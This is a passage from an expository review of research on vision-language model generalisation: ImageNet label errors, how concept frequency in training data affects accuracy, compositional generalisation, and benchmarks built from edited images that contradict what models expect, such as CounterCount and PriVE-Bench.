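Labels from an expert avoid some of these problems. Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 pictures from four classes in the weasel family. On the 47 pictures where the expert contradicted ImageNet, GPT-4o was right on 35 and EVA-02 on 27. Almost all the pictures in the class "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets. After the researchers renamed the class "domestic ferret", GPT-4o identified every picture of one, while EVA-02 identified 60%. The sample is small, but it supports the view that EVA-02 learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. Those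 mistakes account for only part of the gap between the systems, because EVA-02 is also better at telling the classes apart. On images whose single label the annotators confirmed, EVA-02 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o 86.1%.

### Results on newer models

Volkov and colleagues' 2026 study let newer models name the images freely across the whole validation set and found the same pattern. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 71.0% to 77.0% when measured against the new labels, and that of Google's Gemma 4 rose from 69.5% to 74.9%. On the images whose single new label contradicted the old one, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 all scored about 46%, about 10 points above EVA-02. The annotators saw suggestions from vision-language models while checking the labels, which may have favoured models of that kind.

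Volkov and colleagues also cut out each labelled object and tested the systems on the 96,051 crops. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on the crops, while Gemma 4's fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. The researchers think EVA-02's accuracy fell further because classifiers like it were trained on whole photographs, while Gemma 4 was trained on more varied pictures. Training on text-image pairs may also help with pictures that contain writing. On pictures where people needed to read text to identify the object, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, about 9 points above its average for pictures with one valid label.

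A user can also tell a vision-language model which labelling convention to follow. Volkov and colleagues prompted vision-language models to name the dominant object in 323 pictures that had several valid labels but only one kind of object that people noticed immediately. Gemma 4 named that object in 82.0% of them and GPT-5.4 in 79.6%, compared with 74.3% for EVA-02 and 67.8% for Qwen3-VL. EVA-02 takes no instructions, so it can only choose among the objects as it learned to from ImageNet's labels.

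## How far large training sets cover rare concepts and new combinations

CLIP and the vision-language models built on encoders like it learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures or more. They may succeed on so many tests because they have learned to handle pictures unlike any in their training data, or because that data is so varied that few test pictures are unlike it. CLIP's developers, Radford and colleagues, leaned towards the second explanation. They wrote that CLIP does little about the brittleness of neural networks and relies instead on the hope that all data will be "effectively in-distribution". They called this assumption naive because handwritten digits had already violated it.

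CLIP reads computer-printed text well, and such text is common in web pictures. It was only 88% accurate on MNIST's handwritten digits, and a simple classifier did better, though that classifier had trained on MNIST's own digits. CLIP still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so some of what it had learned carried over. The team searched CLIP's 400 million training pictures for anything resembling MNIST and found almost nothing. The web's lack of such pictures is apparently why CLIP found digits that a child can read harder than many specialised tasks.

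### Counting concepts in the training data

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 sets of test tasks and counted how often each appeared in five collections of image-text pairs, the largest with 400 million pairs. They then tested ten versions of CLIP and 24 systems that generate pictures from text, all trained on these collections.

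To count how often a concept appeared, the researchers searched the captions for its name and separately ran an image tagger over the pictures. They counted an image-caption pair only if the concept turned up in both. Checking both matters because web captions often describe something other than the picture. Depending on the collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs.

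For every CLIP model, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. If n is the number of training pairs that contain a concept, then on average

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n,

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Suppose that a concept with 100 training pictures has an accuracy of 20% and that b is 15 points.

| Training pictures of the concept | Accuracy | Extra pictures needed for the last 15 points |
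|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | – |
| 1,000 | 35% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 90,000 |

Each equal step in accuracy costs ten times as many pictures as the one before. If the concept occurs in one web picture in 4 million, a collection of 400 million has 100 examples, and reaching 50% by collecting more of the same would take 40 billion. Doubling the whole collection would add only 4.5 points. (The numbers are invented, and the line has to flatten somewhere, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

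People can learn much faster from a single example. Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. Their average accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they saw one picture of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% without being shown these examples, but it had already been trained on pet photographs from the web.

A common concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the trend even if frequency itself had no effect. Udandarao and colleagues therefore took a collection of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the tests, and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. The line also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a different mix of concepts.

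More than two-thirds of the concepts in the classification tests appeared an almost negligible number of times relative to the size of the training sets. The same concepts tend to be rare everywhere, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their counts in different training sets, so another crawl of the web would leave much the same gaps. A test called *Let It Wag!* contains 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including "eggnog" and "wormsnake". The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

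*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern from an independent count, which used a language model to find synonyms for each concept. CLIP's accuracy was 60% to 80% on ImageNet as a whole but below 10% on more than ten classes, such as "night snake". The vision-language model GPT-4V also often failed to recognise rare concepts.

### Whether rarity itself lowers accuracy

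These counts are for different concepts, and the rare ones may also be harder to recognize. A wormsnake is easy to confuse with other small brown snakes, however many pictures of it a model was trained on. A better test is to keep the concepts the same and change how often they appear in the training data.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, did this by sorting training pictures into 50,000 clusters by appearance and drawing a fresh sample from each cluster on every pass through the data. If cluster i has cᵢ pictures, its share of the sample is

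cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α.

With α = 1, this is ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0, every cluster contributes equally. The team chose α = 0.2, at which a cluster 1,000 times larger than another contributes only about four times as many pictures. They repeated pictures from small clusters to fill those clusters' shares.

With the same amount of training, this raised accuracy on *Let It Wag!* from 36.2% to 46.5% and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%, compared with random sampling from the same collection. Frequency therefore affects accuracy, but exponentially more data is not the only remedy. Part of the problem was that common things took up so much of the random sample that it left out pictures of rare ones the collection already had. In shorter training runs, however, complete equality (α = 0) gave 19.5% on the rare concepts, slightly below the 20.2% from α = 0.2.

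Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP also depends less on class frequency than an ordinary classifier does. Nearly every training step in an ordinary classifier lowers the score of a rare class, whereas many of CLIP's batches leave that class out. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on a random subset of the classes at each step, the classifiers' bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple class-name captions.

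A model can recognise some classes well even when they are rare in its training data. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appear fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs. A CLIP model trained on that collection reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. It recognised 48% of pictures of the Kuvasz, a Hungarian dog breed for which they counted no examples, though the count may have missed some. The model was still less accurate on rare classes on average, but a class's frequency poorly predicts the model's accuracy on that class.

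### The source of CLIP's robustness

Varied training data should help most when test pictures differ from the usual photographs. ImageNet classifiers typically lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also loses less accuracy on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible reasons for CLIP's smaller drops: the size of the training set, its mix of pictures, learning from text, the use of text to name the classes, and CLIP's loss function.

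More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so the team needed a measure that allows for this. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

If classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet scores 69% on ImageNetV2, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

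Earlier experiments had ruled out dataset size as the source of robustness, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on both test sets but leaves a model on the same curve. To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one set of models on this text, as CLIP does, and another on the class labels of the same pictures. Both sets of models followed roughly the same curve, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

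The team then took YFCC-15M, on which CLIP does become more robust, and removed most of the language. They trained an image encoder on the pictures alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, so its effective robustness was similar. Neither changing the wording of the class names nor training on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's made a real difference, which left the mix of pictures as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions contribute indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

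The models trained on ImageNet's Flickr text reached only about 30% accuracy, so training on text might still have improved robustness in stronger models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found that, at high accuracy and with the amount and variety of data held equal, models trained on text were less robust than ordinary classifiers.

Specialising a model can undo some of the gain. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that further training on one distribution can raise accuracy on that distribution while reducing robustness to others. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled pictures, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on shifted test sets fell slightly.

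Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which CLIP remained strongly robust after researchers removed the training pictures most similar to those in the shifted tests, so such pictures do not fully explain its robustness. Wider training data seems both to bring more tests inside the training distribution and to teach features that still work some way outside it.

### New combinations in captions

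Even a very large training set can't cover combinations of concepts as well as it covers single concepts. In LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned images, about 21,700 words occur more than 10,000 times each in the captions. These words form about 236 million possible pairs and 1.7 trillion possible triples. A model that needed examples of every combination would never have enough, so it has to understand new combinations from familiar parts, which researchers call compositional generalisation. nocaps tests a different problem, in which the object itself is missing from the training captions.

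In *Learning to generalize to new compositions in image understanding*, Atzmon, Berant and colleagues (2016) used COCO to test whether captioning systems could describe new combinations of familiar concepts. They reduced captions to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, ride, horse", and divided the data so that no triplet appeared in both training and test. For example, a system might train on men riding horses and dogs lying on sofas, then have to describe a dog riding a horse.

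They retrained Show, Attend and Tell, a captioner that focuses on different parts of the picture as it writes, to produce triplets instead of sentences. They compared it with a simpler model that adds up five scores. Three measure how well the subject, relation and object fit the picture, and two depend on how often the subject occurs with the relation, and the relation with the object, in the training captions. The table shows how often each system's first choice matched a triplet from the picture's captions.

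| System | COCO's usual split | New combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 9.4% | 0.85% |
| Five-score model | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Random choice based on training frequencies | 0.028% | 0.014% |

The five-score model never looks up a complete triplet. Suppose its training captions include "dog, ride, bicycle" and "boy, ride, skateboard". Given an image of a dog on a skateboard, it can score "dog, ride, skateboard" highly because "dog, ride" and "ride, skateboard" both appeared in training. The captioner can memorise whole triplets, and on the new split it matched 15% of those it had trained on. Making the network smaller didn't solve the problem.

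All the scores are low partly because a picture has many correct descriptions. When Atzmon and colleagues checked 100 of the simpler model's answers by hand, 32% described something in the picture. Both systems could output every test triplet, so the captioner failed because of what it had learned rather than its output type.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

CLIP was trained on far more pictures than Atzmon and colleagues' captioner, and it handles new combinations of objects much better. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched two collections of captioned photographs for sets of objects that appeared individually in a model's training data but never together. They tested how well CLIP could find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. It did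 nearly as well on these sets as on familiar combinations.

The frequencies of the separate objects in a combination predicted CLIP's success. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged these frequencies with a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. A rare object lowers this mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. For objects with 1,000,000 and 100 training pictures, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000.

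The test is easier than it sounds. A set of five objects counts as new if the five never appeared together in the training data, even if every pair of them is common there. A system can often find a photograph of a dog and a piano by detecting each object separately, without identifying how they relate.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that unusual company does make familiar objects harder to recognise. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

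PMI = log(p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word))).

If "broom" and "witch" each occur in one caption in 1,000, they would occur together by chance in one caption in a million. If they actually occur together in one in 10,000, that is 100 times the chance rate, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6. Because PMI accounts for how often each word occurs separately, a pair does not score low just because its words are rare.

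Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Average accuracy rose with PMI (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Larger CLIP models only reduced the gap from 14.8 points to 13.4.

An image generator might draw odd pairings less clearly, which would exaggerate the effect. But when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, they still found a gap of 10 points. Training CLIP on such edited photographs cut that gap to 1 point but barely changed the results on the generated pictures, so it did not teach CLIP to ignore unusual pairings in general.

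The effect also appeared in LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its image encoder. Its accuracy on two sets of questions about pictures rose with the PMI of the words in each question and answer, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.70. It tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise objects in combinations it never trained on, as Wiedemer and colleagues found, but less reliably when the combination is unlikely.

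### More pictures or more combinations

Web collections grow in size and variety together, so they can't show which helps with new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated size from variety using simple pictures with controlled properties, such as shape and colour. Each of two properties has n values, and each value appears in k combinations during training. With three shapes, three colours and k = 2, a network trains on six combinations and has to recognise the shape and colour in the other three.

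Networks trained from scratch in this setting were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. For coloured digits, accuracy in recognising the digit fell by about 78%. The networks still recognised other properties, such as an object's colour, fairly well in new combinations.

The team then tried adding more pictures of the same combinations. With three values and k = 1, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations after they used four times as many pictures. This setting is extreme, though. If every circle is red and every square is blue, colour predicts shape perfectly, so adding more red circles can't train the network to use outline rather than colour. The story of the tank detector describes the same problem.

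Accuracy on new combinations improved when the team increased the number of values while keeping the number of pictures fixed, and when they let each value appear in more combinations. With fewer than 10% of the possible combinations in training, the networks did no better than guessing on new ones. With 25% to 75% in training, accuracy reached 60% to 80%, and above that it passed 90% on most datasets. These figures are optimistic because the team used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

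### Additive representations

In the networks that did well on new combinations, the vector for a picture was also close to the sum of a vector for its shape and a vector for its colour. Uselis and colleagues call this structure linearly factored, and it lets a system work out combinations absent from its training data.

Suppose a red circle has the vector (1, 1), a blue circle (3, 1) and a red square (1, 4). Changing red to blue adds (2, 0), whatever the shape, so a blue square should be at (1, 4) + (2, 0) = (3, 4). A classifier can assign the region around that point to blue squares before it has processed one.

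Uselis and colleagues proved that if the features are exactly additive, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify every other combination correctly. With ten shapes and ten colours, 20 combinations would be enough for all 100. One combination per value is not enough, because it gives only the sum of each pair's shape and colour vectors, with no way to separate them. The proof assumes additive features, but in the experiments networks developed strongly additive features only after training on most of the combinations.

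The team tested whether large pretrained models already have such features, using CLIP and two early versions of the DINO image encoder. They estimated a vector for each value from two combinations and used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model recognised at least one property with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best with colours, and the second version of DINO did best with shape, size and orientation, but no model was accurate on everything. When the team instead trained small classifiers on the models' features, all of the classifiers beat a network trained from scratch, but they still improved as they saw more combinations.

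In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that additive features are necessary as well as useful. They consider yes/no properties and a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features for each property. The classifier must recognise every combination of properties after training on any suitable small set, and must give the same probabilities whichever set it trained on. With ten properties, there are 1,024 combinations, and a suitable set could be one starting picture and ten others that each change a single property. Under these conditions, the features must be additive, and the directions for different properties must be at right angles.

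The requirement for identical probabilities is strict, and the team describe it as an idealisation. Real models meet the conditions only in part. CLIP, DINO and SigLIP all have partly additive features, and models whose features are closer to additive do better on new combinations.

Purely additive features cannot distinguish a cat on a person from a person on a cat, because both pictures get the same sum of the vectors for "cat", "person" and "on". Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts does not record which property belongs to which object or how objects are arranged. To tell such pictures apart, a system also needs features for the arrangement, and its training data is least likely to show the unusual arrangements.

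## Images that contradict what the training data made likely

A vision-language model asked how many ears a rabbit in a picture has can count them, or it can recognise a rabbit and recall that rabbits have two. An ordinary photograph doesn't show which method the model used, because both give the same answer, just as "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" were either both true or both false of every training photograph in the tank story. With a picture of a four-eared rabbit, counting gives four and recall gives two. Researchers call an image counterfactual if it has been edited to contradict what is usually true of its subject.

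The output type doesn't stand in the way here, since "four" is an ordinary word in the model's vocabulary. The obstacle is the output distribution. Suppose training has made two-eared rabbits 10,000 times as likely as four-eared ones, and the features the model computes from the picture are 1,000 times as likely if the rabbit has four ears. By Bayes' rule, the odds of four ears against two are

(1/10,000) × 1,000 = 0.1,

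so "two" is still the better bet. If the features were a million times as likely with four ears, the odds would be 100 and the answer would change to "four". (The numbers are invented, and no model does this sum explicitly.) Log loss rewards this kind of weighing, and on ordinary photographs it is sensible, because a rabbit that seems to have four ears is probably two rabbits sitting close together. On an edited picture it produces a mistake. A strong expectation can cause that mistake, but so can weak visual evidence.

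### Objects that captioners invented

Captioning systems showed the problem early, by mentioning things that were not in the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a measure of this called CHAIR:

CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the picture / all mentioned objects.

If a caption mentions a dog, a bench and a frisbee, and the picture has no frisbee, the score is 1/3. The researchers found that captioners that did better on measures such as CIDEr did not always invent fewer objects.

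CHAIR can't detect a guess that happens to be right. Most of ImageNet's "desktop computer" pictures also show a keyboard, so a captioner could mention a keyboard every time, even with no sign of one in its features, and usually be right.

### CounterCount

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested counting with 554 pairs of images. They had an image generator make a realistic picture of a familiar subject, then had it change how many of one part the subject had and leave everything else alone. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. The team checked every pair by hand and regenerated those in which the change was unclear. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from mammals to flags and company logos.

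The models answered questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" by choosing one of four numbers, which always included the true count and the usual one. For a parrot with four legs, the options were two, three, four and five. The team kept most counts small so that difficulty with counting would affect the results less.

| | Ordinary images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
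| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

On the edited images, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have made it about 33%. The multiple-choice options did not cause these errors, because average accuracy was slightly lower, at 46.8%, when the models wrote the number themselves.

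The 77% includes some plain miscounts. A model that overlooks two tails on a three-tailed dog gives the usual count without using anything it learned about dogs. Pictures with a part removed don't have this ambiguity, because overlooking a leg on a three-legged cat gives two, not four. Yet the models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models' answers follow what their training data made likely.

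The effect varied with the subject. Models gave the usual count for 73% of the edited pictures of bugs but only 9% of the building pictures, where accuracy reached 82%. Expectation probably explains part of this difference, since the number of chimneys varies from cottage to cottage, while insects almost always have the same number of legs. But insects also have more parts to count, and accuracy was 69% when the true count was two and only 20% when it was seven or more.

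The comparison favours the people in two ways. The human score uses the majority answer of 25 people per image, which removes most individual mistakes. Each person also had to pass a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were edited, so they knew to expect odd counts, while the models had no such preparation. Neither advantage is likely to explain a gap of 48 points, but an unprepared person working alone might well score below 97.5%.

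The models do not represent the best of late 2026 either. Fourteen had downloadable weights, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are not their makers' strongest systems. Alzahrani and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. In most model families, larger versions did better on edited images, although in Gemma 3 they did worse. The largest Gemma 4 model had the best score, 64.6%.

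Rabbits, ears and the number four are all common in training data, and these pictures are novel only in how they combine them. CounterCount therefore measures how far an expectation distorts a model's reading of familiar things, and it can't show what a model would do with an animal it had never seen. The team did not search any model's training data for similar pictures, so "unusual" here means contrary to common knowledge, and similar pictures may have appeared in training.

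### Warnings, blurring and attention

If recognising the subject leads a model to recall the usual count, making the subject harder to recognise should help it count correctly. The team blurred everything except the counted parts, which left a bird's legs sharp but hid most of the bird. In another test, they told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what was visible. They also let four of the models reason at length before answering.

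| Change | Models tested | Accuracy on edited images | Usual count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Every change helped a little, but average accuracy was only 53.8% even with the warning. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models' expectation must come from the parrot in the picture rather than the word in the question.

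The last row of the table reports a test of whether models compute the right evidence but fail to use it. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention weight when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For a small Gemma 3 model, the difference was 19.6%.

To see whether more attention would improve the answers, the researchers increased it directly. Attention weights come from a softmax, so adding ln α to the scores of some inputs multiplies their exponentials by α. If the counted parts have 10% of a head's attention and α is 3, their new share is

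0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

All 14 models improved, by between 0.9 and 5.8 points, without receiving any new information, so at least some of the evidence for the right answer was already inside the networks. But the gains are small, and the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model using the same test pictures. The method also relies on boxes that people drew around the counted parts. For most of the errors, the experiment does not show whether the evidence was there at all.

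### Blue strawberries

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for colour. It introduced Visual CounterFact, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour or at the wrong relative size. For the colour test, the researchers took 575 pictures of objects with a well-known colour and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. They chose new colours to which LLaVA-NeXT, one of the tested models, assigned a low probability for that object, such as blue for a strawberry.

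They then asked two questions about each picture: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The table shows how often each model answered correctly. The correct answer to the second question is always the usual colour.

| Model | "This", ordinary | "This", recoloured | "Most", ordinary | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
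| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Recolouring an object lowered the models' scores by at most 4.2 points when the question was about the object in the picture. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. But when the models were shown a blue strawberry and asked about strawberries in general, they often answered "blue". They had learned the usual colour, since they gave it when the strawberry in the picture was red, but the recoloured picture changed their answer.

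To locate the conflict, Golovanevsky and colleagues converted the network's intermediate states into answers, layer by layer. When the question was about most strawberries and the picture showed a blue one, LLaVA-NeXT's probability for "red" rose in the middle and later layers, then gave way to "blue" near the end. The team could also push a model towards one answer or the other. For each picture i, they recorded the network's internal state h after each of the two questions and averaged the difference over all D pictures:

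S = (1/D) Σ (hᵢ for "this" − hᵢ for "most").

Adding S to the state shifts answers towards what the picture shows, and subtracting it shifts them towards what is usual. On average, this method switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from what is usual to what the picture shows.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, repeated the colour test on five models with similar results. Accuracy was 86% to 96% when the question and the picture didn't conflict, but fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% when the question was about the usual colour and the picture showed another. They traced the ability to give the usual colour to between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's attention heads. Switching those heads off changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture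 itself. These models name the visible colour by default and need those additional heads to give the usual one.

### Why colour differs from counting

CounterCount tested only counts, and Visual CounterFact tested only colours and sizes, so the reason for the difference can only be inferred. More capable models can't be the reason, because Visual CounterFact's three models are older than CounterCount's and have about 7 billion weights each, while some of CounterCount's are several times larger.

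The Bayes calculation suggests two explanations, one of which is that images give stronger evidence of colour than of leg count. A model can get the colour from almost any patch of a blue strawberry, but to count legs it has to find each one, keep it separate from the others and combine the results. The researchers also avoided colour changes that are easy to confuse, such as red to orange, whereas three legs and four legs look much alike.

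The other explanation is that the models have weaker expectations about colour. The web has plenty of unripe strawberries and brightly coloured toy elephants, but very few five-legged dogs. The size test suggests this is not the whole explanation. A fly bigger than a strawberry is at least as odd as a blue strawberry, but the three models still correctly judged which of two objects was bigger in 82% to 94% of the edited pictures. A large difference in size is easy to see, so stronger visual evidence explains both results better.

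Models also do worse at counting than at colour when nobody has edited the pictures to contradict a familiar fact. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 picture questions that ordinary adults can answer within a minute. All eight models tested scored higher on colour than on counting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, reached 65.4% on colour and 27.5% on counting. The size of the gap may depend on which questions the team kept, since they removed those that models already answered reliably. Some of the counting questions are also far harder than CounterCount's, including one whose answer is 106 rings.

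### PriVE-Bench

Poor counting can't explain every failure on edited images. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built PriVE-Bench, a test with 1,469 edited images of five kinds. Four of the kinds show a missing part, an unusual number of parts, an altered logo or pattern on clothing, or a familiar object with the wrong attributes. The fifth is a brain scan in which the tumour has been replaced with the same tumour from another type of scan, and the model has to notice that the two don't match.

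GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. The six models with downloadable weights scored between 27.5% and 40.3% on the edited images. When the models were wrong, they nearly always gave the usual answer. Averaged over the models, the usual answer made up 77.9% of responses for counting and 68.4% for clothing, where the edits changed logos and patterns and answering mostly required no counting.

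These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the main prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question. Sun and colleagues intended this as a stress test. It shows how easily a reminder can outweigh a picture, but it can't separate the effect of expectations learned in training from the effect of the prompt reinforcing them. The models answered only 61% to 84% of the questions correctly on ordinary images, so some questions were hard even without a conflict.

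The team also tested whether a better view would help by showing the models either a crop of the relevant region or an enlarged panel of it, without any hint about the edit. The better of the two views raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5. For the other six models, the change ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.5. Enlarging the region lowered average accuracy on counting by 3.1 points. Showing the original and edited pictures side by side helped seven of the eight models, including GPT-5 by 7.8 points, but it turns the task into one of comparison.

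As a test of novelty, PriVE-Bench covers more kinds of contradiction than CounterCount, but many of its original pictures came from the web and may have been in the models' training data. Image generators made or edited others, and patterns those generators learned from their own training data can show up in the pictures.

### Tests of ordinary perception

Most of the models in these studies are small or out of date, but several tests from November 2026 include the strongest models. Those tests use pictures that are easy for people and were not designed to contradict a usual fact.

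In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also measured whether a model was right consistently across variants and repeated tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, although there was no family they could not answer. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, answers four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning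 helped much less with perception than with text. The 96% to 98% figures therefore overstate how well the models did on the pictures alone.

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions instead of reusing published ones, so models could not have memorised the answers. But mugs and neon signs are familiar things, and the exam includes no measure of how far each picture departs from what is usual. It shows that the best models seldom fail on new pictures of a familiar kind, and that their failures are inconsistent.

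Results on HumanSightBench are much less favourable. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% overall, even though Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of three tries was right. The difference from Humanity's First Exam comes at least partly from how the two teams chose their questions. At least one of five models had to get each of the exam's starting questions wrong at least once in four tries, which is a fairly low bar, while Su and colleagues dropped questions that models had already mastered. Scores on the remaining questions can be used to rank models and find their weaknesses, but not to estimate how often they make mistakes in everyday use.

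In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of spatial question about real scenes. It scored 85.6% on questions that involve judging distances against a threshold, some of which also require counting nearby objects, while people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models. Even so, the late-2026 results don't justify saying that models can't count or can't see.

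Models are worse at inferring what a picture implies than at recognizing what it shows. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as why a person in a video stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%. Without the pictures and videos, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so guessing what usually happens is rarely enough. This control complements edited images by checking that a question needs its picture, but it doesn't check that the picture contradicts what a model would predict.

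HumanSightBench contains contradictions of that kind, though not by design. One picture has a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Su and colleagues asked four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, to copy the text. Each model wrote "grito" on all three tries. "Grito" is Spanish for "shout", and jagged speech bubbles normally contain shouts. The researchers give this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens.
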